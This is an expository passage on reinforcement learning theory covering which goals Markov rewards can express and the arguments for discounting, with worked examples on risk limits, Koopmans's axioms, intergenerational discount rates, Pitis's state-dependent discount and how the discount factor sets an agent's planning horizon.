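The relief agent and the Tileworld break only the fifth axiom. Other goals, including one from biology, conflict with expected utility itself. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, consider an animal that must gather food while keeping its risk of death within a limit. Suppose the limit is 10%. Plan A brings in 4 units of food at a risk of 10%, and plan B brings in 10 units at a risk of 20%. Plan A is better because plan B exceeds the limit.

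If a fair coin decides whether the animal carries out its plan or stays at home, where there is no food and no danger, plan A yields 2 units on average at a 5% risk, and plan B yields 5 units at a 10% risk. Both risks are within the limit, so B is now better. The independence axiom rules out this reversal. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that goals of maximising one quantity while keeping the expected amount of another within a limit can violate both independence and continuity.

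Such a goal may not be reasonable. Once the coin has sent the animal out on plan B, the animal faces a 20% risk, which it would have refused without the coin. The plan was acceptable only because of a safe outcome that did not occur. Bowling and colleagues find it hard to accept that the best choice after a given history should depend on alternatives that never happened. Someone who agrees will keep the axiom and revise the goal, for instance by limiting the risk on each outing.

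Continuity excludes strict priorities. Suppose a designer wants a delivery robot never to accept any added probability of injuring someone in exchange for speed. Continuity requires some probability of injury, however small, at which a fast delivery with that risk is exactly as good as a slow, safe one, but for this designer no such probability exists. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Melvin Hausner's older result that, without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers in order of priority, where a later number matters only if the earlier ones tie. The paper identifies a condition under which representing the preferences takes at least two rewards. Optimal policies then keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, but optimal policies for goals with limits like the animal's do not.

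Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) also question completeness in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values, such as happiness and justice, that may have no common measure. A designer who writes down a reward has to compare such values anyway. Hamidi and Deacon think that evolution also violates completeness, since nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers. Their example is less convincing because no agent has to choose between being grass and being a grasshopper.

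Skalse and Abate consider goals that rank policies by combining their values under several Markov rewards. They prove that if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. Any rule that ranks policies differently from every weighted sum therefore cannot be expressed by a single Markov reward. Such rules include strict priorities, counting how many targets a policy meets, and judging a policy by its worst score, except in degenerate cases, such as when the same reward always gives the worst score.

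A weighted sum of scores can't express the goal of maximizing the worst score. Suppose a care robot can devote itself to one of two patients, which is worth 10 to that patient and 0 to the other, or divide its time, which is worth 5 to each. Dividing its time is best by this goal, because the worst score is then 5 instead of 0. With weights w₁ and w₂, devoting itself to the first patient scores 10w₁, devoting itself to the second scores 10w₂, and dividing its time scores 5w₁ + 5w₂. The last score is the average of the other two, so no weights can make it exceed both.

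Two rewards with a limit on each can express some tasks that one reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives the example of taking a different action in each state. Action 1 earns nothing, and action 2 earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second. A policy is acceptable if its discounted total is at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second. With γ = 0.9, π₁₂ totals 4.74 and −4.74, and π₂₁ totals 5.26 and −5.26, so both pass. The policy π₁₁ fails the first limit because it totals 0 on both rewards, and π₂₂ fails the second because it totals 10 and −10. Together, the limits require the agent to take action 2 some of the time but not always. Miura proves that enough rewards with limits can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy visits states and takes actions exactly as often as an unacceptable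 one. However, the agent then has to satisfy several limits instead of maximising one number.

Attitudes to risk raise a different problem. Many people would prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists often represent this caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the amount received. The certain 5 then scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. With a utility on runs, the designer can take the square root of the total reward. Adjusting the rewards at each step does not generally have the same effect.

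Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable runs in the same order give totals that differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant shift. A Markov reward therefore cannot express caution about another reward's total in the usual ways, such as by taking its square root or logarithm. This is because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, which a Markov reward cannot take into account.

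Bowling and colleagues give an example of this dependence. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, say with equal probability, and then chooses between another 0 and 1. Its designer scores each policy by the average total minus λ times the variance of the total. If the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, and the policy scores 1.5 − 0.25λ. If it always chooses the opposite of the number it received, its total is always 1, and the policy scores 1. The second policy is better when λ is above 2, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first number. A Markov reward always has an optimal policy that needs no such memory.

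The impossibility result about risk covers all conceivable runs, including many that cannot occur in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that it can fail when restricted to possible runs. For example, if each state can be reached by only one route from the start, the state determines everything that came before, so the designer can build any transformation of the total into the rewards. But they argue that this would require detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the resulting reward would not give the same behaviour in other environments.

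Skalse and Abate make the same reply about what they call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is an instruction to always remain able to return to the start. The agent need not go back, but it must not enter a state from which it can't. In any one environment, a reward can easily express this by penalizing every state with no way back. But a doorway may lock behind the agent in one building and not in another, so the penalty should apply only in the first. They prove that every modal task has a suitable Markov reward in each individual environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the modal part makes no difference to the ranking.

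When the designer knows the environment, as in the grid, this may make the right numbers hard to find, which was another complaint in the first section, but it doesn't limit what utilities on states can express. The difficulty can still be serious in practice. An agent may train in a simulation that differs from the real world, and people use reinforcement learning largely because they don't want to list the dangerous states by hand. Abel and colleagues found a similar limit for tasks defined as sets of acceptable policies. Some of these tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

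### Whether the examples are contrived

Some quite ordinary goals cannot be expressed with Markov rewards. The relief agent's goal is one, and it has the same structure as the requirement that an agent take different actions in two states, which nobody wants for its own sake. The Tileworld ratio is also unlikely to have been contrived as a counterexample, because Wooldridge used it to illustrate utilities on runs years before anyone proved the theorem that rules out a Markov reward for it.

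The sceptic is right, though, that in both of these examples the value of a step depends on an earlier event that the state leaves out. A complete description of the present may include the missing information, as it did for the bridge. But if the villagers had eaten the first delivery before the second trip, even a complete description might hold no trace of it. Abel and colleagues take the states as given and defend the restriction to Markov rewards on practical grounds, since the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that a reward on whole histories may be unreasonable to learn.

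Adding memory does not make it possible to express the goals of the animal with its limit on risk, or of the designer who refuses to trade injury against speed. Their preferences violate the independence or continuity axiom, while an agent that maximises the expected utility of its runs always satisfies both. So Wooldridge's preferred remedy, assigning utilities to runs instead of states, would fail for these goals too. Whether this is a defect of utilities or of the goals depends on whether one accepts the axioms as requirements of rationality, which the theorem cannot settle.

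Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare ways of specifying goals to languages. On their account, rewards and the rules for adding them up are like a grammar, and the meaning of a reward is the preference over policies that it produces. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two quite different sets of numbers can mean the same thing. Markov rewards are one such language, and Abel and Ho list average reward, limits, strict priorities and temporal logic (formulas about what always or eventually happens) among those that can express more. They also stress that Markov rewards have the advantage of letting an agent compute good policies efficiently by working backwards from the values of later states. They leave open which axioms, if any, a goal ought to satisfy.

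Abel and Ho overstate the 2021 theorem when they say it shows that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no reward function can express. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for every other expresses any such set. The example that proves the original theorem needs two states.

A designer cannot simply move to a more expressive language whenever Markov rewards fall short. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives by the policy rankings each can produce, and found that they do not form a single order from least to most expressive. Average reward, temporal logic and three other formalisms can each express a task that the other four cannot. The most expressive formalisms in the comparison can express everything the others can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of them is practical to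 optimise in general.

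## What discounting does and what could justify it

The discounted sum is the standard rule in reinforcement learning, even though it cannot express the relief agent's goal or the Tileworld ratio. Much of its appeal is that it can compare runs that never end. Under a plain sum, a factory agent that earns 1 at every step forever and one that earns 2 both have infinite totals, so the sum doesn't rank the second agent higher.

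### Finite values for endless runs

Suppose that every state's utility lies between −u_max and u_max. The discounted value of a run is then at most

u_max + γ·u_max + γ²·u_max + … = u_max / (1 − γ)

To check this, call the sum on the left S. Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so S − γS = u_max. With γ = 0.9, earning 1 forever is worth 10 and earning 2 forever is worth 20, which puts the two factory agents in the right order. Adding a constant c to every state's utility adds c/(1 − γ) to every endless run, so it no longer matters where the designer puts zero, as it did for plain sums of runs of different lengths. (It still matters if some runs end and others don't.)

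As in the rule that Bowling and colleagues derived, the value of a run is the utility of its first state plus γ times the value of the rest. In an MDP, the expected value of being in state s under a given policy is therefore

V(s) = u(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s) · V(s′)

where s′ ranges over the possible next states. V is the value function, and the equation is one form of the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

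Take a machine that earns 1 in each step when it works and 0 when it is broken. A working machine breaks with probability 0.1 per step, and a broken one returns to work with probability 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the endless sum reduces to two equations:

V(working) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9·V(working) + 0.1·V(broken)]

V(broken) = 0 + 0.9 × [0.5·V(working) + 0.5·V(broken)]

The solution is 8.59 for a working machine and 7.03 for a broken one. A computer can find these numbers by starting with a guess of 0 for both, putting the guesses into the right-hand sides, and using the results as the next guesses. The first pass gives 1 and 0, and the second gives 1.81 and 0.45. After 50 passes, both numbers are within 0.05 of the solution.

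This works from any starting guess because each pass shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. For two sets of guesses, V and W, subtracting one right-hand side from the other cancels u(s) and leaves γ times an average of the gaps between V and W, which cannot be larger than γ times the largest gap. The equations therefore have only one solution. A pass leaves a solution unchanged, so the largest gap between two solutions could be no larger than γ times itself, and must be zero. The argument also holds if the agent picks the best action in each state instead of following a given policy.

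With γ = 1, the equation is no longer guaranteed to have exactly one solution. If an agent earns 1 forever, the equation becomes V = 1 + V, which has no solution. If it earns 0 forever, the equation becomes V = V, which is true for every number.

### Discounting as a convenience

These properties might be reason enough to use a discount factor γ, whether or not later good matters less. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that researchers in the field have historically used a constant discount for practical reasons like these.

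Discounting for convenience can change what the agent does. Suppose it can receive a reward of 1 now or 2 in ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70, so the agent takes the 1. If the designer wanted the larger total, the agent is now optimizing for a different goal.

Moving γ closer to 1 makes this less likely, but the passes converge more slowly and the values become very sensitive to γ. Pitis points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant income by over 10%. The right γ also depends on how long a step lasts. If an engineer doubles how often an agent acts, a discount of 0.9 per step has to become √0.9, or about 0.95, to keep the goal the same. So even a designer who regards γ as a technicality needs some idea of what it should represent.

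### A constant chance that the run ends

Discounting can represent the risk that the run will end. Suppose that after each step the run continues with probability γ and otherwise ends, and that nothing after the end has value. The run reaches step t only if it continues t times in a row, which has probability γᵗ. The utility at step t therefore has weight γᵗ in the expected undiscounted sum, just as it does in the discounted sum. So an agent that discounts at γ and expects to run forever ranks policies the same way as an agent that doesn't discount but has a constant chance of ending after each step.

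The risk of a permanent breakdown is a good reason to discount when an agent really faces it, and the designer can measure that risk to set the discount factor γ. If a robot has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently in each hour, γ is 0.99 per hour, and an hour's work a hundred hours from now counts 0.37 times as much as an hour's work now.

The facts have to fit quite closely, though. The chance must be the same in every state and the agent must be unable to influence it. If the robot is twice as likely to break down when it carries a heavy load, a single γ gives it no reason to travel light. And if the designer's model already includes breakdowns among the possible transitions, as the grid includes cells where the game ends, adding a discount for them counts the same danger twice. (A designer who is unsure of the chance needs a discount with a different shape.)

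### Interest and growth

Investors discount future money because money they have today can earn interest. At 5% interest, 100 today becomes 105 next year, so 105 next year is worth 100 today, and the discount factor γ is 1/1.05, or about 0.95 per year. This calculation is right for an agent that manages money and can invest and borrow at a known rate.

The present value of a distant benefit depends heavily on the discount rate. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, calculates that one unit of money fifty years from now is worth 0.61 today at 1%, 0.14 at 4% and less than 0.01 at 10%. The United States government set a rate of 10% for public investments in 1972 and cut it to 7% in 1992, although short-term treasury bills, which carry very little risk, had returned an average of 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978. Economists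 also disagree about the rate. Chambers and Echenique, in *On multiple discount rates*, cite a survey in which over 2,000 economists gave the rate they would use for long-term projects. The mean was 3.96% and the standard deviation 2.94%. At one standard deviation below and above the mean, or about 1% and 7%, the present values of a benefit a century away differ by a factor of about 320.

Markets cannot settle how much to discount the future. Millner and Heal show in *Choosing the Future* (2021) that if people could trade every good for every future date and circumstance, everyone would discount a little extra consumption next year at the same rate, which would equal the return on investment. But people not yet born cannot trade, and the longest government bonds typically run for 30 years. Broome adds in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992) that private returns leave out the damage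 investment does to others, for example through greenhouse gases. Much of that damage lies in the future, so correcting the returns for it requires a discount rate for harm, which is what the market was supposed to provide.

There is a more basic reason not to use an interest rate for γ. Interest rates apply to goods, and the aggregation rule applies to utilities. Economists connect the two with the formula

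discount rate for goods = ρ + θg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption rises by 1%, a further unit is worth about θ% less. ρ is the pure rate of time preference, the rate at which utility itself loses value with delay. Arrow's tentative figures are 1% for ρ, 1.5 for θ and 1.2% for g, which give a discount rate of 2.8%. Growth accounts for 1.8 percentage points of this. Properly assigned utilities already reflect that a tenth meal is worth less than a first, so discounting them at 2.8% would count that effect twice. Only ρ belongs in γ, and it is the hardest term to justify.

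### Koopmans's axioms

Perhaps nobody has to assume that earlier good is better, because it follows from something else. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, considered endless streams of consumption and showed that five conditions on how someone values them imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams:

- Continuity: streams that differ only slightly have nearly the same value.
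- Sensitivity: some change to the first period alone changes the value of a stream.
- Non-complementarity: the ranking of outcomes in the first period does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows does not depend on the first period.
- Stationarity: as before, putting the same period in front of two streams never changes their ranking.
- Boundedness: there is a best stream and a worst one.

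None of these conditions refers to a preference for the present, but they lead to one. Suppose the value of a stream is the utility of its first period plus β times the value of the rest. Stationarity requires β to be positive. If β were 1, the value V of a stream with the same outcome g in every period would satisfy V = u(g) + V, so u(g) would have to be 0. This would be true of every outcome, so the first period would never matter, which contradicts sensitivity. If β were above 1, putting n identical periods in front of two streams of unequal value would multiply the gap between their values by βⁿ. For large enough n, the gap would exceed the one between the best stream and the worst, which is impossible. So β lies between 0 and 1.

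The argument assumed that values add up in this way, which requires slightly more than non-complementarity. According to Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, it is enough to add the assumption that trade-offs between the first two periods never depend on later ones. The paper also corrects a flaw in Koopmans’ work, which applied his axioms to all streams without noticing that this forces utility to be bounded. If utility could grow without limit, some stream would double its utility every period. With a discount factor of 0.9, each discounted term would then be 1.8 times the one before, so the sum would diverge.

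In the repaired theorem, utility can be unbounded, but every stream under consideration has to be "tail robust". If a stream is better than receiving some constant outcome forever, it must remain better when that constant replaces everything after a sufficiently distant date, and likewise if it is worse. A comparison therefore cannot depend only on the very remote future. Suppose a designer wants a contaminated site to end up permanently safe, however long that takes. The designer prefers a century of danger followed by permanent safety to a site that is permanently half safe. But if the half-safe condition replaces everything after some date, however distant, both streams end the same way and the designer no longer prefers either. This violates tail robustness, so the axioms exclude the goal before any discount is introduced.

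Non-complementarity and stationarity are also open to question. The bridge example from the second section violates non-complementarity, because building the western half is worthwhile only if the eastern half follows. Stationarity means that someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. Broome sees "no particular appeal" in stationarity, and Chambers and Echenique object that people may value smoothness for its own sake. A level stream might be better than one that starts low and climbs, but if both follow the same very poor year, the climbing stream might be better because it avoids a sudden jump.

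Koopmans's result is best read as a list of what one must give up to avoid discounting infinite streams. It matters little when runs are finite, because the undiscounted sum then gives every run a value. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues covers finite histories, so it allows a discount factor of 1.

### Whether later good counts for less

Many philosophers and economists think that when the utilities stand for people's wellbeing, a pure preference for earlier good is wrong. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Broome traces this objection to Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, who held that from a universal point of view, the value of people's happiness cannot depend on when they live. Broome doesn't think this settles the question, because a generation might be entitled to favour itself.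 But he puts the burden of proof on those who discount, and finds that most of their arguments fail.

Broome also points out that if every generation uses the same value function with a constant discount rate, each must count its successors for less than itself but, oddly, its predecessors for more. Shakespeare seems to have thought that literary immortality was a great benefit to an author. If he was right, people can still benefit him by spreading his fame. Because he lived 400 years ago, a pure rate of 1% a year would make that benefit count for more than fifty times as much as the same benefit to someone alive now.

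Defenders of discounting have a reply based on Koopmans. As HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains, sensitivity is an ethical condition as well as a mathematical one, since it stops a planner from ignoring one generation's loss merely because infinitely many others gain. Arrow gives an example in which only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up yields a small benefit to every later generation forever. Without discounting, the benefits add up to infinity, so as long as the first generation has given up less than its entire income, it should give up more.

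Arrow gets a similar result when every generation can invest. In a standard model of saving without pure time preference, the best plan is to save a fraction 1/θ of income, whatever the return on capital. Arrow cites estimates that put θ at 1.5 or less, so the plan requires people to save at least two thirds of their income. He considers this an unacceptable demand and concludes that the pure rate must be positive, tentatively about 1%. He does not deny that morality requires treating generations alike, but thinks people need not comply with it completely, because they also have obligations to themselves.

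But a rate of 1% barely reduces the demand. If the return on capital is α, adding a pure rate ρ to the model changes the savings ratio to

(1 − ρ/α) / θ

With α = 5%, ρ = 1% and θ = 1.5, people should still save 53% of their income. Lowering this to 20% would require a pure rate of 3.5%, at which the wellbeing of people a century from now counts for only about 3% as much as ours. The philosopher Derek Parfit replies that wanting to avoid excessive sacrifice is no reason for a positive discount rate. Broome agrees and suggests instead assigning a large negative value to any generation falling below some minimum level of wellbeing. This protects every generation equally, and a designer can build it into the utilities without changing γ.

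In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) address the problem of infinite totals in another way. Humanity will probably die out at some unknown time. If the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, and each person's utility is bounded above and below, then expected total utility is finite without any pure time preference. Each generation's wellbeing is weighted by the probability that the generation will exist, so everyone who does exist counts equally. Because the total also depends on population size, later generations can count for more than earlier ones while the expected population grows.

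The extinction argument applies the earlier reasoning about a constant chance of ending to humanity, but doesn't require the chance to be constant. Broome accepts that the risk of extinction is in a sense a reason to discount the wellbeing of future generations, but he leaves it out of the pure rate because he accounts for uncertainty separately. The two approaches differ only in where they count the risk, since both give a generation less weight in decisions because it might not exist, and not merely because it comes later. The extinction argument does little to prevent excessive sacrifice, because a small risk of extinction acts like a small ρ in the savings formula and so leaves the savings ratio close to 1/θ.

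The argument for pure time preference that Broome takes most seriously appeals to special relationships. If parents may favour their children over strangers, perhaps a generation may favour the next one over later ones. Parfit accepted this up to a point, but held that the weight of distant people should not shrink towards zero and that the permission does not cover inflicting grave harm. A constant discount factor violates both conditions. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen replies to Parfit's objections and thinks the idea works best for decisions that concern the global community as a whole.

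For a designer, it matters whose preference γ is supposed to express. A customer who wants parcels sooner has a good reason to make the agent hurry, and a penalty per step, like the 0.04 in the grid, can express that preference. If the utilities stand for benefits to other people, the case for a pure discount is weak, and the better arguments for discounting concern risk, growth or fairness. Tarsney, in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, concludes that discount rates are "at best a poor proxy" for such considerations in climate policy. A designer who can represent these considerations directly has little reason to use a discount rate instead.

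### Three paths along a cliff

Even someone who is happy to discount might doubt that one rate suits every situation. Pitis tests this with an agent that walks along the side of a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths. Staying on the low path forever is worth 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50. The agent can climb down one level at a time but never back up. Pitis also assigns values to four routes that end on the low path:

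| Route | Value |
|---|---|
| Start on the middle path and climb down at once | 80 |
| Spend one extra step on the middle path first | 70 |
| Start on the high path and climb down at once, twice | 70 |
| Spend one extra step on the high path first | 60 |

If the model has only three states, one for each path, no rewards with a constant γ reproduce these numbers, even though nothing about them looks irrational.

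The reason is that waiting one step before climbing down lowers the value of either upper path by 10. With a constant γ, waiting a second step lowers it by a further 10γ, a third by 10γ², and so on, so never climbing down lowers it by 10/(1 − γ) in total on both paths. At γ = 0.9 this total is 100, so staying on the high path is worth 70 − 100 = −30 and staying on the middle path is worth 80 − 100 = −20. Whatever γ is, staying on the middle path is worth 10 more than staying on the high one, although it should be worth 50 less.

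The assigned values imply that waiting forever costs 20 on the high path and 80 on the middle one. This is possible if successive delays lose their importance faster on the high path, which means discounting more heavily there. Pitis lets the discount depend on the state and the action, so that the value of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy is

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · (expected value from the next state onwards)

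where R is the reward and Γ replaces γ. These numbers fit:

| Action | R | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 10 | 0.9 |
| Climb from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| Climb from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |

Staying on the high path forever is now worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and staying on the middle path is worth 0. Waiting one step on the high path and then climbing down is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as required. Waiting two steps is worth 55 and waiting three is worth 52.5. As the wait gets longer, the value approaches the 50 for never leaving.

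If a run may end at any step, as described earlier, these rates could naturally be read as the agent's chances of surviving each step. On the high path, for example, rockfalls might end the run with probability one half at each step. A constant γ would then require every path to be equally dangerous.

Pitis derives the variable rate from seven axioms. Four are the axioms of expected utility. The others require the agent to ignore differences between policies that never affect what happens, to rank plans in the same way just before and just after taking an action, and to care less and less about changes to a plan that lie further and further in the future. None of them implies that Γ is constant, or even that it is always below 1. Suppose that an agent trying to stay on the high path slips down to the middle one half the time, and that Γ for staying is 1.2. The value X of trying to stay, and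 climbing down to the low path after a slip, satisfies

X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5·X + 0.5 × 80)

so X = 182.5. It is finite because the agent stays on the path only half the time, which reduces the effective factor to 0.6.

A constant rate can still make the right policy optimal. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, there are rewards that give the best policy its true value in every state. With γ = 0.9, the agent on the cliff correctly climbs down at once. Only the ranking of worse policies is wrong, but that ranking matters for an agent that has not found the best policy. Calculating these rewards also requires knowing the value of the best policy in advance. The variable rate avoids both problems but requires a separate discount for every state and action.

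### Discounting and the three complaints

Discounting addresses one of the three complaints in the first section, short-sightedness. In the grid, an agent that looked one step ahead could not tell which way the goal lay. Working backwards from the +1 cell with γ = 0.9 gives the cells on a shortest route values of 0.86, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.52, and the start a value of 0.43. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest value now reaches the goal, still looking only one step ahead. The plain sum also works in the grid, where reaching the goal ends the run. Discounting works for runs that never end as well, though most of the weight then falls on roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps.

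Discounting doesn't address the objection that suitable numbers may not exist, and it makes some simple goals impossible to express. Suppose an agent must deliver a parcel eventually, and it doesn't matter when. Compare a run in which the agent delivers at step t with one in which it behaves identically until then but never delivers. If state utilities are bounded by u_max in absolute value, the values of the two runs differ by at most 2γᵗ·u_max/(1 − γ), which approaches zero as t grows. So if delivery is worth the same at every t, never delivering must be worth exactly as much. Taking the maximum of the state utilities avoids this problem.

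Discounting adds to the complaint that the right numbers are hard to find, because the designer must also choose the discount factor γ. If the discount stands for a breakdown rate or an interest rate, the designer can measure that rate. Otherwise, choosing γ is another value judgement, and people find it hard to see what a small change in γ will do.

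## How the discount factor sets the planning horizon

Suppose an agent can either earn 1 at every step from now on, or earn nothing for n steps and then 3 at every step forever. Waiting earns more in the long run. Its total catches up after 1.5n steps and then gains a further 2 with each step.

An agent that discounts will wait only if n is small enough. Earning 1 from the start has a discounted value of 1/(1 − γ). Waiting has a value of 3γⁿ/(1 − γ), because the income of 3 starts n steps later. The agent therefore waits if

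γⁿ > 1/3

γ must exceed about 0.896 for the agent to wait 10 steps, 0.989 for 100 steps, and 0.9989 for 1,000 steps. The last two values differ by only about 0.01, but an agent with the higher one will wait ten times as long.

### From a discount factor to a number of steps

Discount factors are easier to compare when expressed as numbers of steps. The most common measure is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). This is the sum of all the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, so a constant reward that continues forever with discounting is worth as much as the same reward for 1/(1 − γ) steps without discounting. If γ is the chance that the run continues after each step, as in the last section, the effective horizon is also the expected length of the run.

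One can also measure the horizon by how quickly the remaining weight shrinks. The steps from h onwards carry a share γʰ of the total weight. That share falls to one half after ln(½)/ln γ steps. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, treats this half-life as the agent's horizon. The share falls to a smaller tolerance ε after ln ε/ln γ steps, rounded up, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the ε-effective horizon. The table uses ε = 1%, and its last column gives the longest wait the agent accepts to earn 3 per step instead of 1.

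| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Steps until 1% of the weight is left | Longest wait accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 109 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 1,098 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry more than a third of the total weight, and a large enough reward can make the agent wait much longer than the horizon. But the reward needed grows exponentially with the delay. With γ = 0.99, an agent that could earn 1 per step now will wait 1,000 steps only if it can then earn more than 23,000 per step.

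Hutter points out that for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. A horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The same problem arises in the choice between 1 and 3. For any γ below 1, there is some n beyond which the agent does not wait, although waiting earns more in the long run for every n.

### How long a step lasts

These numbers are measured in steps, so the horizon in real time depends on how long the designer makes each step. With γ = 0.99, the half-life is 69 seconds for an agent that acts once a second and 69 days for one that acts once a day.

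OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had a discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, according to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019). That is a tiny discount per step, but the steps are short. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the game runs at 30 frames per second and the program acts on every fourth frame. That makes 7.5 steps per second, so 6,300 steps last only 14 minutes. A game takes about 45 minutes, so at the start, a reward for winning at the end had only about 4% of its full weight.

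If an agent acts twice as often, γ must be replaced by its square root to keep the same planning horizon in seconds, as in the last section. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) gives the general conversion. If γ is the discount for one second, a step of δ seconds needs a discount of γ^δ. The designer must also multiply each step's utility by δ, so that acting more often does not by itself increase total utility. If the designer shortens the steps without changing γ, the agent's planning horizon in seconds shrinks too.

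*Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on training robots to handle objects, derives the conversion from the requirement that an extra delay s reduce an outcome's weight by the same factor, however long the agent has already waited. If D(t) is the weight after a delay t, then D(t + s) = D(t)·D(s), and the only continuous solutions have the form D(t) = e^(−λt). For a step of length h, γ is therefore e^(−λh).

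*Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) applies this kind of scaling to a simulated pendulum. The agent acts every 50, 10 or 2 milliseconds, with discount factors of 0.99, 0.998 and 0.9996 respectively, so the effective horizon is always 5 seconds. If γ had stayed at 0.99, the agent acting every 2 milliseconds would have had a horizon of 0.2 seconds.

Some engineers use a simpler formula. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode*, trained agents to control a simulated engine in which combustion waves travel around a ring-shaped chamber. They set γ = 1 − Δt/T, where Δt is the step length and T is a chosen horizon, both in the simulation's time units. Most of their agents used T = 10, which trained better than a fixed γ. This setting keeps the effective horizon at exactly 10 time units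 for any step length, but the formula matches the exponential conversion only when steps are short. An outcome 8 time units away has a weight of 0.44 if the agent acts every 0.25 units, but only 0.2 if it acts every 8.

When the time between decisions varies, the designer also has to choose whether γ applies to each small unit of time or to each decision. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) describes both options for an agent that directs a group of elevators. With γ = 0.99, rewards that follow a gap of 60 units have a weight of 0.55 if the agent discounts per unit of time and 0.99 if it discounts per decision. An agent that discounts per decision therefore has no reason to prefer a quick trip to a slow one if both earn the same reward.

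These conversions preserve a horizon that someone has already chosen, but they don't determine what it should be, because γ is "part of the objective, not the physical sample interval", as Lee (2026) writes in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*.

### Harms far in the future

Discounting shrinks distant losses just as it shrinks distant gains. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 1,000,000 that is due in 2,000 steps has a present value of

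1,000,000 × 0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

so the agent would accept it in exchange for an immediate gain of 0.01. With γ = 0.999 the same loss counts for about 135,000, which is over 70 million times as much. A designer who picked 0.99 because it made the computation converge faster may have had no opinion about losses 2,000 steps away, but the agent will act on one.

The loss counts for more as it gets closer. Once it is within 1,374 steps, the agent will give up 1 unit of utility to prevent it. If prevention is still possible then, the discount may do no damage. The discount is dangerous when the last chance to act comes early, such as when a builder chooses the material for a container that must not leak. If that chance comes 2,000 steps before the loss, the agent will not give up even 0.01 units to prevent it. A 1,000-step test would not reveal the problem.

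Entering a larger number for the loss does not solve the problem. For a loss 2,000 steps away to have a present value of 1,000,000, the designer would have to set it at about 540 trillion. But a utility on states assigns the same number to a state whenever it occurs, so if the loss were one step away, the agent would give up almost anything to avoid it.

When utilities are bounded, even an endless catastrophe counts for little if it starts late enough, as with the late parcel delivery in the last section. With γ = 0.99, everything from step 2,000 onwards can change the value of a run by less than two ten-millionths of the amount that the current step can.

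### A goal that the agent never reaches

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent does not pursue a goal that lies well within its effective horizon. The example has six states, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts in state 0, and state 5 is the goal. On each step it moves up or down by one, except that moving down from 0 leaves it at 0. A move from state x costs x + 1. When the agent reaches the goal, it can stop and incur no further cost.

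Going straight to the goal incurs a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at 0 incurs a penalty of 1 per step forever, so the total grows without limit. An agent that minimises the undiscounted sum therefore goes to the goal.

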